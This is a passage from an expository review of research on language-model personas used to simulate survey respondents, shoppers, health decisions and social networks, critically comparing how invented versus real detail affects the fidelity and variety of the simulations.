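Invented detail cannot make a persona more like a particular person. Suppose a researcher knows only that a woman is 32, Hispanic and from Texas. A language model can add that she is a financial analyst who corrects other people's grammar, but it made this up from the same few facts. If X stands for the known facts, Z for the invented ones and Y for the woman's real answer, then

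P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X).

Invented detail can still change a simulation, because the model answers as if the detail were true. A realistic mix of invented jobs, habits and opinions might give a simulated population some of the variety that short profiles lack, but an unrealistic mix shifts the whole population's answers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured this shift. They sampled 1,000 people per US state from census data and described them at four levels of detail:

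- age, sex, race and state, with nothing invented
- the same facts plus education, job, income, marital status and similar items, which a model chose mostly from fixed lists
- all of these plus personality scores, habits, religion, ideology and party, also supplied by a model
- a free-form life story that a model wrote from the census facts

In one study, six open models generated about a million personas, and each model then answered as the personas the others had written. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them in the 2024 presidential election, the personas with no invented details came closest to the real result. The simulated vote became more Democratic as the model added more detail, until every state voted for Kamala Harris. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted the same way, although the models had probably seen those results in training.

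Letting the model write the profiles undoes the correction that Argyle and colleagues made to GPT-3's mix of backstories. Suppose half of a state's voters are Democrats and half are Republicans, but the model writes "Democrat" into 70 percent of the profiles. If 95 percent of the personas in each party vote for that party, the simulated Democratic share is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68 percent, instead of the 50 percent that the correct mix would give.

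Party labels are probably not the whole explanation, because the life stories had no field for party. Li and colleagues found that the stories were more cheerful and emotional than the tables of facts. The stories often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues suggest that this tone skews the answers, but they did not vary the tone to test this.

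Li and colleagues also wrote 20 questions on other subjects. Personas with more invented detail were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheap polluting one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The researchers had no human answers to these questions, so the results show that the personas' answers shifted, but not whether they were wrong. They published the work as a position paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and called for a more rigorous science of persona generation.

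Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave a 120-question personality test to four sets of 600 personas, all played by DeepSeek-V3, and compared the average score for each trait at each age with the average for real people. The table shows the distance between the simulated and real averages, so lower is better.

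| Personas | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written profiles | 32.2 | 21.1 | 28.7 | 34.5 | 37.9 | 70.3 |
| Same profiles, with instructions to answer honestly | 26.5 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 29.2 | 30.5 | 63.5 |
| Profiles written like a novel, at least 2,000 words each | 10.0 | 30.8 | 11.9 | 27.6 | 26.0 | 51.2 |
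| Characters from human-written fiction | 4.9 | 13.8 | 11.1 | 13.2 | 7.3 | 23.8 |

Bai and colleagues describe the falling totals as a scaling law, in which more detailed and realistic profiles bring simulated personalities steadily closer to human ones. But the second row changed only the instructions, and the last row replaced invented people with fictional characters, who are not a sample of any real population. Only the step to the novel-like profiles clearly added detail, and it moved extraversion further from the human curve. The scores also compare averages by age, so they don't measure how well a persona matches an individual.

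The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the details the model invented by default were too positive. The standard personas of Bai and colleagues were too agreeable and conscientious and not neurotic enough. When the novel-like prompt called for characters with fears as well as goals, neuroticism moved most of the way to the human level. Invented text may therefore make a group average more accurate when it counteracts the model's positive bias, and less accurate when it adds to that bias.

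Bai and colleagues also had five personas take the test 300 times each with a stripped-down profile, and again with a full one. Scores varied less between repeats with the full profiles. When software sorted the results into five groups, the groups also matched the personas more closely with full profiles, scoring 0.98 instead of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. The added detail made the personas more consistent and easier to tell apart, but the experiment cannot show that it made them more accurate, because invented characters have no true answers to compare against.

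### Longer lists of attributes

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that personas became more alike as they gained attributes, an effect they call *persona manifold collapse*. The researchers started with age and gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background. Each persona answered a fixed set of questions on subjects such as advertising and web design.

While a model writes an answer, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over a persona's answers to get one list, v, for each persona. They then computed the distance between every two personas i and j and averaged the results:

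distance between i and j = √( Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² ).

The table shows the average distance in two large models, each before and after post-training.

| Attributes | Qwen-72B, before | Qwen-72B, after | Llama 3.2 90B, before | Llama 3.2 90B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 9.1 | 14.4 | 8.2 | 14.2 |
| + education | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| + decision style | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| + background | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
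| Total fall | 35% | 59% | 29% | 55% |

The largest fall, 59 percent, matches the paper's headline figure of nearly 60 percent. A caption elsewhere in the paper has different distances for the last steps, 9.79 and 5.41, and includes a fifth level that is not in the table. Education alone accounts for four-fifths of the fall in the post-trained Qwen model.

The distance between personas ended up about the same in the models before and after post-training, although Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the collapse worse. The distance fell further in the post-trained models because their age-and-gender personas started unusually far apart.

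This distance is a doubtful measure of behaviour. The internal numbers reflect the wording of an answer as well as the choice it expresses, so two personas can be far apart and still choose the same option. Averaging could also explain some of the shrinkage. If a model gave k independent attributes equal weight and averaged their effects, typical distances would be proportional to 1/√k. Going from two attributes to five would then cut them by 37 percent, even though every attribute still had an effect.

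The researchers' own checks gave mixed results. When they described the same attributes in different formats, the distance in Qwen-72B ranged from 9.9 for a 12-token table to 15.4 for a 2,050-token narrative, but both formats predicted a tweet's engagement with 58.8 percent accuracy. In a smaller Qwen model, however, the format with the smallest distance was also the least accurate. Combinations of attributes that matched human answers well produced personas two to three times as far apart as combinations that matched badly. That comparison used ten personas of each kind and varied which attributes they had, so it does not show the effect of adding attributes.

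Another test measured whether groups that disagree strongly in real life also disagree when simulated. Across three tasks, the correlation between real and simulated disagreement ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. This fits the evidence of flattened groups, but the researchers included only pairs of groups that disagreed strongly, which tends to lower a correlation. They also did not compare short personas with long ones on this test.

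The marketing tests did make that comparison. Each persona predicted how people would respond to a company's tweets or emails. The researchers averaged the predictions and classed each message as high or low in engagement. The table shows the percentage of messages they classed correctly.

| Persona | Fashion tweets | Airline tweets | Technology tweets | Average for tweets | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
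| None | 48.9 | 51.2 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Age and gender | 61.2 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 70.0 |
| Automatically generated customer profile | 50.6 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 58.6 |
| Brand's customer profile | 51.5 | 47.3 | 53.5 | 50.7 | |

The paper's reported averages, 61.80, 52.66 and 50.74 percent, match its detailed results but cover only tweets. On tweets, the detailed profiles did little better than a coin toss. GPT-5.2 wrote customer profiles after searching the web, so most of their detail was invented, and they described each brand's ideal customers. The age-and-gender personas may have done better because they covered a broader public, not because they were shorter. Either way, the test measures a whole audience's response, so it cannot show which persona best predicts one person.

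Lengthening a persona without adding new attributes had little effect. Bhattacharyya and colleagues added 1,200 to 1,500 tokens of prose to each of ten personas and compared the personas' moral judgements with people's. The added text changed the agreement score by at most 0.04, and the best persona scored 0.82. The useful attributes differed between models and tasks, so the results do not show which attributes to include in general.

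### Answers from the same person

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, built two personas for each of several thousand people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. One had seven demographic facts. The other added the person's own answers to a European survey on health, ageing and retirement, bringing the total to about 175 items. Data protection rules limited the researchers to a model they could run themselves, Qwen3 14B. They removed one question at a time from the persona and had the model predict the missing answer.

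Across 15 questions, the average total variation distance from the human answers fell from 0.42 to 0.28 with the survey personas, which were closer on 12 questions. The distance fell most, from 0.64 to 0.15, on whether people need help reading medical instructions. It did not fall on recent sadness, life satisfaction or changes in memory.

Predictions of individuals also improved. The table shows correlations across people for the three questions with numerical answers. The last column shows results for a random forest, a statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same question.

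| Question | Demographics | Survey answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

For life satisfaction, adding survey answers improved the correlation but not the match to the overall distribution, so detail can improve one level of fidelity without improving another. Survey answers also did little to reduce hyper-rationality. When asked what €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10 percent interest, nearly all the demographic personas gave the correct €2,420. The survey personas made a few more mistakes, but still far fewer than people did.

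The researchers then tried to reproduce an older study of 270 working Americans, which had linked retirement saving to financial knowledge, thinking about the future and tolerance for risk. They built new personas from the 2004 General Social Survey, with an average of 465 answers each. These survey personas gave more varied answers than the demographic personas on three of the four scales. Age and gender accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in the survey personas' saving, compared with 17 percent for the demographic personas.

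The older study's main finding was a set of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The table shows standardised effects on saving, and an asterisk marks those that could easily be due to chance.

| Factor | Real people | Demographic personas | Survey personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial knowledge | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Thinking about the future | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
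| Risk tolerance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.05* |
| Risk tolerance × future | 0.13 | −0.02* | −0.09 |
| Knowledge × future | 0.00* | 0.05* | 0.09 |
| All three together | −0.19 | −0.05* | −0.09 |

Garzón and colleagues, who include Michael Bernstein of Simile, emphasise that only the survey personas recovered significant interactions. They acknowledge that these personas reproduced the three-way interaction at half its real size, reversed the sign of another and produced one that was absent among real people. The demographic personas reproduced the simple effects more accurately. These results are weak evidence that survey answers help personas reproduce how attitudes combine, and better evidence that they restore some variety.

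### Hundreds of answers from a German panel

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) measured how much each extra batch of a person's answers helps. They built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Each twin had 38 demographic facts, then up to 728 of the person's other answers, added in four equal batches. Three open models predicted answers to 183 questions that were not in the twins' data. The table shows averages across the models and four ways of prompting them.

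| Answers added to the demographics | 0 | 182 | 364 | 546 | 728 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.7% | 68.6% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 73.9% |
| Correlation across people | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The full record added about 5 points of accuracy and 0.22 to the correlation, but the last 182 answers barely improved the correlation. The average spread ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.09, so the twins' answers did not become more alike as the personas grew. This is direct evidence against a general collapse in behaviour, although the models and kinds of detail differed from those Bhattacharyya and colleagues used.

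Detail helped most on the questions that the model answered poorly without it. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted the questions by how well the model answered them with an empty persona. For one model, the full record added 8.6 points of accuracy on the hardest third and 2.2 points on the easiest.

The researchers expected the most varied questions to distinguish people best, but adding those first worked no better than adding batches chosen at random. The format mattered more. Giving the model the raw questions and answers instead of a written summary raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Gemma 4 and 7.2 for Ministral 3, but only 0.8 for Qwen 3, which could be chance. The summaries lost precision. For example, one participant chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for becoming annoyed when others take her attention away, but the summary said only that she does not become annoyed.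 The format hardly affected the correlation across people. The raw answers also used nearly three times as many tokens.

The best version reached a correlation of 0.59, three times the mega-study's. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann picked the 183 test questions at random from the same survey as the persona's answers, so many were closely related to those answers. About 120 concerned migration, housing, employment or income, and only seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. Someone's rent, job and household equipment are good predictors of their other living conditions, but not necessarily of their reaction to a new product. The study mainly compared the twins with an empty persona, not with the most common human answer, so it is also unclear how much they would improve on predicting that answer for everyone.

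### Earlier answers on other subjects

Jia and colleagues set a harder test with their Dutch panel. For the main comparison, they built personas from answers that 500 people gave to one-off surveys before 2023, then used them to predict the same people's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

| Information in the prompt | Exact matches | Distance from the human distribution |
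|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| + written summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| + earlier answers with similar wording | 52.9% | 0.315 |
| + earlier answers with similar meaning, instead | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Background facts provided more than half of the gain in exact matches and about two-thirds of the gain in the distribution. The person's earlier answers raised exact matches by another 2.4 points. Choosing the earlier answers most relevant to the question did only about one point better than the summary.

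The kind of question mattered more than the kind of persona. Simulated distributions were closest to human ones for family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, and furthest for social integration and for leisure and personality. For individuals, the personas did best on questions with few options that most people answer alike, and on people with common patterns of answers. The largest errors were for people with unusual answers, whom archetypes already fail to capture.

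### Which detail is worth collecting

The gain from adding a person's own words or answers to demographics varies widely between studies:

| Study | Score | Demographics | With the person's own words or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German panel | Correlation across people | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Retirement study, three numerical questions | Correlation across people | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Mega-study | Correlation across people | 0.145 | 0.197 |
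| Interview study | Exact matches | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Dutch panel, GPT-5.4 | Exact matches | 50.7% | 53.1% |

The large gains come from studies whose personas overlapped with the test questions. The German and retirement twins answered questions from the same survey that supplied their profiles, and the interviews often stated or implied the answers. In the mega-study and the Dutch panel, the questions were less closely related to the information in the personas, and hundreds of extra answers helped little. The retirement study's gain ranged from 0.06 for life expectancy to 0.20 for working after 63.

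This explanation rests on comparing studies with different people, models and scores. None of these experiments kept the number of answers fixed and varied only how closely those answers related to the question. But the explanation agrees with the gap that Ahn and colleagues found within one data set between policy views and unrelated questions.

A company building personas should prefer people's real answers to invented biographies, and keep the original wording if the model can handle the length. If it wants to predict who will buy a new toothpaste, a few answers about brushing habits and past purchases will probably help more than hundreds about politics and housing. For an average across all customers, demographic facts may be enough, and invented detail is more likely to add bias than useful information.

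## Purchases, health decisions and other behaviour

Most of the tests so far compared a persona's answers with a person's, but companies and health departments also want to predict behaviour, such as who will buy a toothpaste or who will stay at home. Researchers test simulations of behaviour against three kinds of human data. *Records* show what people did in ordinary life, such as what they bought or whom they followed online. *Experiments* show what people did in a situation that researchers set up. *Stated intentions* are what people say they would do.

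Matching people's stated intentions is the weakest evidence that a simulation can predict their behaviour. If 60 of 100 people say they will buy a product and 30 of them do, a simulation that reproduces the survey exactly will predict twice the real sales.

### Imagined purchases

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used stated purchase intentions. In 2010, 52 Koreans in their twenties imagined a weekly shopping trip on which they could choose from three brands of instant noodles. For each of 12 promotions, such as a coupon for one brand or a free gift with another, they said whether they would buy, which brand they would choose and how many packs. Ten language models answered the same questions, with personas built from the respondents' profiles. The models are unlikely to have seen the respondents' answers in training, because nobody had published them.

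The models did best on brands. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, had a correlation of 0.96 with the human choices across brands and promotions. The prompt probably helped, because it stated how each respondent divided their preference among the three brands, for example 50, 30 and 20 percent.

The models did worse at predicting whether people would buy at all. About 95 percent of the human answers were yes, and four of the ten models output yes under every promotion. No model beat a baseline that used the overall human yes rate for every promotion.

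The quantities show most clearly how a good average can mislead. The table compares three models with two baselines that use the human answers, with errors and distances in packs.

| Prediction | Error in the average | Correlation across promotions | Wasserstein distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 0.48 | 1.97 |
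| All human answers pooled, for every promotion | 0.58 | 0 | 0.64 |
| The human average for each promotion, with no spread | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the closest of the ten models to the human distribution, but it was still more than twice as far from it as the pooled answers, which ignore the promotion. Qwen3-VL 8B had the smallest error in the average, but its distribution was further from the human one than Gemini's. The models mostly gave similar quantities for everyone and missed the spread and the tail of human answers, even though each persona stated how many packs the person usually bought each week.

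The promotions changed people's answers only slightly, which makes the pooled baseline hard to beat. Moon and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they did not test whether personas matched individuals. They found that models matched people's answers less well when asked to reason first. Averaged over all models and questions, the correlation across promotions fell from 0.76 without reasoning to 0.69 with a structured chain of reasoning. They suggest that writing out a justification commits the model to one answer.

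### Records of real shoppers

*The Persona Fidelity Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, used records: the reviews of about 268,000 Amazon users. The researchers turned each user's preferences into a list of numbers, so that users with similar tastes are close together. Their method builds on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person who gives products i and j the scores sᵢ and sⱼ prefers i with probability

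exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)).

They then placed personas in the same space by asking them about a set of test products and converting their written replies to ratings, much as in the Colgate-Palmolive method. Some personas were free-form, and others started from a real user's history.

Using real histories cut one measure of the distance between the simulated and real populations by a factor of about 30. But the coverage, meaning the share of real users with a persona nearby, was still only 4.6 to 9.4 percent. The personas were also much too alike. The researchers measured this with *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, a and b:

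cosine = Σ aₖbₖ / ( √Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ² ).

The similarity score is 1 when two people's preferences point in the same direction. Within groups, the personas averaged 0.94 to 0.99, while the matching real users averaged 0.56 to 0.68. The personas were more alike than the real users across two open models and four sets of products.

The same personas scored 0.72 to 0.85 on ranking accuracy, but this measure, like a correlation across questions, probably gives high scores for matching average tastes. Measurement may also explain some of the gap in variety, because the real users' positions come from reviews and the personas' from converted text. Reviews are an incomplete record, since many buyers never write one.

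Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2026) compared simulated food ratings and reviews with those of real users. Personas that only listed traits did not capture preferences well, and personas that combined traits with free text did best.

Some teams have gone further and compared simulated shoppers with click records. Zanjani Foumani, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *SimPersona*, worked at Shopify, which hosts online shops. Instead of defining archetypes by age or income, they let software sort buyers into 256 types by what they had looked at, put in a cart and bought. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3 14B, to shop as each type, then sent it to 42 live shops that it had not seen in training. The comparison covered 8.37 million real buyers. For each type in each shop, they calculated

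alignment = 1 − |real rate − simulated rate|,

once for adding a product to the cart and once for going to the checkout, and averaged the two.

The average alignment was 79 percent. It fell to about 58 percent when the researchers compared each simulated type with buyers of a different type, so the types carried information. The score is lenient for rare events, because if 2 percent of real buyers check out and no simulated buyer does, the alignment is 98 percent. The researchers reduced this problem by separately scoring buyers who purchased, abandoned the checkout, only filled a cart or only browsed. Alignment was 95 percent for those who only browsed and 72 percent for those who purchased.

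This is still a test of groups, and it is easier than predicting a new purchase. A buyer's type already reflects how often that buyer filled a cart and checked out, and the prompt says whether the shopper has come to buy or to browse, so the simulation mostly has to reproduce behaviour it was built from. It failed to reproduce the difference in how widely types explore. Types that should have explored little averaged 1.34 searches and page views per visit, and types that should have explored a lot averaged 1.39.

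Matching a person's own actions is much harder. Zanjani Foumani and colleagues cite an earlier study of real online customers in which the best shopping agents with written personas reproduced only 11.9 percent of buyers' actions.

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared people with simulated copies of them as both shopped with Rufus, Amazon's AI assistant. The copies resembled the people in how often they completed the task, whether they bought something and how long they talked to the assistant, but they looked at a wider range of products before deciding. An online shop could use such copies to check that its assistant works, but they would mislead it about how many products customers compare.

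### Where people click

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) studied a simpler action in *What Would GPT Click*. In a first-click test, a person sees a picture of a web page or app, gets a task such as buying a membership, and clicks where they would start. The researchers used 12 such studies, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks, that organisations had run for their own purposes. The human data are recorded clicks, but from a test rather than ordinary use.

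The main simulation used GPT-4.1. One prompt described the whole group of participants, including their ages, education and relevant experience, and asked how many of them would click each element. The comparison came out as follows:

| Measure | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Different elements clicked per task | 9.00 | 5.38 |
| Normalised entropy of clicks | 0.61 | 0.43 |

GPT-4.1 and the human participants clicked the same element most often in 71 percent of tasks, but their click distributions differed significantly in 53 percent. GPT-4.1 usually gave one element nearly all the clicks, often because its label shared words with the task. Its few other clicks often went to elements that people ignored, such as the search field when most participants used the menu. It also did not reproduce some of people's most common mistakes, such as confusing two labels with similar names.

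Simulating participants one at a time was far worse. The entropy fell to 0.02, and the personas clicked an average of 1.16 different elements per task, so almost all of them clicked the same one. Designers use first-click tests to find where people go wrong, and these personas would reveal almost none of those errors. Using GPT-5.2, reasoning, or settings that make replies more random did not solve the problem.

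The researchers work for UXtweak, whose platform supplied the studies. The company has a commercial interest in research with real users, but the researchers' numbers agree with those from other teams. People also had to choose from everything in the picture, while the model chose from a list of clickable elements because it could not give accurate coordinates.

### Puzzles and difficult decisions

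In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona acts in line with its stated character. They focused on *cognitive reflection*, the habit of checking a first impulse. One of their puzzles is how much dirt there is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and answer 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt.

The human data come from an online experiment with 473 adults in the UK and the US. Participants solved four published puzzles and four new ones that the researchers assembled, filled in personality questionnaires, and wrote what they would do in two situations. The puzzles show how people reason, but the written decisions are stated intentions.

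Claude Sonnet 4.6 (in four versions), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro each simulated 471 people. Each persona listed the person's demographics, personality scores, how much they enjoy thinking, and a level of reflection from 0 to 4.

The traits assigned to the personas explained 74 to 93 percent of the variance in their questionnaire scores for enjoyment of thinking, and 79 to 96 percent for personality traits. This is a weak test, since the prompt already stated those traits.

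The puzzles were a stronger one. The table shows the results on the newly assembled puzzles, where a *lure* is the tempting wrong answer, such as 27.

| | Answers that were lures |
|---|---|
| People | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all four versions | 0% |

Every Claude Sonnet 4.6 persona solved every puzzle, including the personas with the lowest level of reflection. In the other three simulations, 49 to 82 percent of personas got all four new puzzles right, compared with 8 percent of people. Most of the remaining personas solved none or only one, so the simulations largely missed people who solve two or three.

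On the published puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5's personas gave lures 33 percent of the time on average, the same as people would if they had not seen the puzzles before. But half of the personas made no mistakes, and the other half made nearly all of them. The personas' scores on the two sets of puzzles also had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97, compared with 0.36 for people. The models seem to have treated reflection as an instruction to fail or succeed at puzzles, while real people find some puzzles harder than others.

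Reasoning had the opposite effect here to the one it had on the noodle shoppers. When the researchers switched it off in Claude Sonnet 5, lures fell from 17 to 2 percent of answers in a smaller test with 150 personas. Perhaps a model needs reasoning to work out which mistake a less reflective person would make. Other models varied widely on the puzzles. Claude Fable 5 gave lures in 36 percent of answers, the closest to people, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave one lure in 2,400 answers.

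The written decisions were also too uniform. In one situation, a social media video contradicts a doctor's advice about a medicine, and in the other, reviews disagree about a restaurant booked for a friend's birthday. Three language models coded every response for 15 behaviours, and the table shows seven of them.

| Behaviour | People | Range of the seven simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Consult a qualified professional | 69% | 99–100% |
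| Consult regulators, journals or official guidance | 30% | 70–92% |
| Check hygiene or other official records | 14% | 46–92% |
| Express worry about the medicine | 56% | 86–99% |
| Appeal to fairness or loyalty | 22% | 47–75% |
| Delay or refuse the medicine without doubting the video or stating a condition for taking it | 16% | 0–1% |
| Refuse the medicine outright and express worry | 6% | 0% to 1% |

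Weatherhead and colleagues counted a behaviour as badly distorted if its simulated rate was off by at least 20 percentage points. They found 8 to 11 such behaviours in each simulation, all more common than in reality, and conclude that the models overproduce behaviours but almost never underproduce them. However, a behaviour that 16 percent of people show cannot fall by 20 points, so it would not count as badly distorted even if it disappeared from the simulation. The last two rows matter to a health department planning a campaign against false medical claims, because the people it most needs to reach are almost absent from the simulated population.

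The assigned level of reflection did affect some decisions. Personas with higher levels consulted regulators more often in all seven simulations, as more reflective people do. But in five of the seven, they asked friends or family about the medicine less often, whereas more reflective people ask them more often.

### Vaccination and quarantine

Two studies are more directly relevant to the kind of health decisions in the New York epidemic simulation, which had no data on individual people's decisions to compare its results with.

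*Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making* (Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues, 2025) uses stated intentions from the Understanding America Study, a long-running US survey that asked people throughout 2020 how likely they were to get a coronavirus vaccine once one was available. Four small open models answered as personas with an age, gender, income, race, education and level of worry. Each prompt also described one quarter of 2020.

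The share of real people who did not intend to get vaccinated rose from about 25 percent in the first quarter to more than 40 percent in the third. Llama 3 closely matched the first figure but underestimated the share later. Galactica and Ministral overestimated it in both the first and third quarters, although Ministral came closest in the fourth. A close match in one quarter was therefore poor evidence that a model would match in the next.

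The researchers also reduced variety by asking each question three times and keeping the majority answer. A model that refuses the vaccine 25 percent of the time will refuse it in at least two of three replies only 16 percent of the time. Averaging the replies, as Chopra and colleagues did in New York, would have kept the figure at 25 percent.

The size of the differences between groups depended on the model. The researchers divided the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, so 1 means no difference. For education, this ratio was 0.06 with Gemma 2 and 0.94 with Galactica. They did not report the same ratio for the survey, so it is unclear which model is closer to reality. For race, they found that most models made the groups more alike than they were in the survey. The direction of the real racial gap is hard to tell because the paper defines "vaccine acceptance" as the share of people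 who would not get vaccinated.

*The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment in which students at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad played a game on their phones. A virtual disease spread between players who came near one another. Each day for 15 days, a player could quarantine, which was safe and earned 5 points, or stay active and risk infection. Staying active earned 10 points in one randomly assigned group and 15 in the other. Points improved a player's chance of winning a gift card.

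The researchers simulated about 456 players with four open models. Each persona had four scores from the players' survey answers: how likely they thought infection was, how serious it would be, how confident they were of following quarantine, and how well they thought quarantine worked. Every day, the model received these scores along with the player's health, points and share of infected contacts, and had to answer yes or no.

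To see how far beliefs explained behaviour, they fitted a formula that predicts how often a player quarantines from the four scores and the player's group. They measured its fit with the Cox–Snell pseudo R²:

pseudo R² = 1 − (L₀ / L₁)^(2/n),

where L₀ is the probability of the observed decisions under a formula without these predictors, L₁ is their probability under the formula with them, and n is the number of observations. The result was 0.055 for the simulated players and 0.072 for the real ones. Ferencz and colleagues call the two values comparable.

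Both pseudo R² values are very low, so a player's beliefs and group were poor predictors of how often that player quarantined, in the game or in the simulation. The similarity between the values is also weak evidence of a good simulation. Two populations can have the same pseudo R² even if beliefs have opposite effects in them, and the researchers did not compare each simulated player with the person whose scores it had.

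Perceived seriousness was the strongest predictor of quarantining in the simulation, where one more point on its six-point scale raised the odds by about 39 percent. A higher cost of quarantine lowered the odds, as it did among people. But among people, strong health beliefs changed how much the cost mattered, and the simulation showed no clear sign of this.

The models also differed in consistency. The researchers ran a small version with 50 players ten times and compared each player's decisions on the same day between pairs of runs. Llama 3 70B's decisions matched almost every time, while Nemotron 120B's matched about 60 percent of the time, the rate expected if a player chose one option with a probability of 72 percent every day. The researchers suggest that such variable models may be more realistic. But random decisions, like weekly draws from an archetype, do not create lasting differences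 between players.

Each model ran the full game only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance. The researchers also told players that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom, and quarantine rates did not differ significantly between the four countries. The prompt described location only in terms of crowding and infection risk, so this result is weak evidence about whether the models can simulate cultural differences.

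### Who follows whom

Small differences in personas can grow when simulated people react to one another, as in Granovetter's crowds. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, tested this on a simulated Twitter-like network of 500 users, all running on GPT-4o mini. The personas were based on answers to the American National Election Studies. One might be a married data analyst from California who voted for Joe Biden, is a strong Democrat, loves scientists and hates Donald Trump.

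At each step, a user saw ten posts, five of them chosen to favour the opposing party. The user could repost one, share a news story or do nothing. After reposting, the user read the author's profile and decided whether to follow them. The researchers measured mixing between parties with the E–I index:

E–I = (links between parties − links within parties) / all links.

With the full personas, almost no links crossed party lines, compared with 20 to 33 percent (an index of −0.60 to −0.34) in real Twitter records from an earlier study.

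The researchers then removed, in turn, statements about whom the person loves and hates, which party they belong to, and how they voted. Removing these from the public profiles made no significant difference. Removing the first two from the personas significantly increased the links between parties, and removing the vote increased them further. The personas still included general views, such as being slightly liberal.

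GPT-4o mini apparently responded to each political statement as an instruction to behave like a partisan, although the survey's respondents also have friends, hobbies and jobs that shape whom they follow. Michailidis and Santos describe their results as preliminary, and GPT-4o mini is an old model. They had no records of respondents' online behaviour, so more mixing with the shorter personas does not prove that those personas are more accurate. The results do show that a researcher testing a new feed on such a network could mistake the effect of three lines in a persona for a property of social media.

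## Methods for restoring lost variety

Researchers have tried to restore the missing variety by changing the set of personas, the model that plays them, or the estimate they compute from the answers. They have mostly tested these methods on groups, and few tests compare a simulated person with a real one.

### Choosing a better set of personas

A set of personas can misrepresent a population before any of them is used to answer a question. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, addressed this problem using real people's writing and personality scores. They collected blog posts, Reddit submissions and tweets, kept authors with at least six posts, and had a language model summarise each author in up to 100 words. Quality checks left about 160,000 personas.

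A language model then took a Big Five personality test as each persona. The researchers compared the results with the answers of one million people from 223 countries and regions, and gave each persona a weight:

w = (density of people who answer like this) / (density of personas who answer like this)

Suppose half of all people are introverts but only a fifth of the personas are. Each introverted persona then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each other persona gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The researchers kept the 70 percent of personas with the highest weights, then sampled 5,000 of them, favouring personas whose answers were close to those of real people.

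The table shows the average of four measures of distance from human answers, where lower is better. The three other questionnaires were not used to choose the personas.

| Personas | Big Five test | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing set | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| From real posts, unweighted | 0.264 | 0.239 |
| From real posts, weighted | 0.186 | 0.226 |

Weighting's large gain on the Big Five test is partly circular, because the researchers chose the personas to match those same human answers. On the other questionnaires, the unweighted personas were already 29 percent closer to people than the best existing set, and weighting cut the remaining distance by only 5 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from using real people's writing. Weighting also changes only how often each persona appears, so it cannot add a kind of person that none of the personas resembles.

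The researchers also report "individual-level consistency", but this measure compares the correlations between traits in the simulated and human populations and does not match any persona with its author. The average error in these correlations was 0.37, against 0.44 for the best existing set. Both errors are large, since correlations range from −1 to 1.

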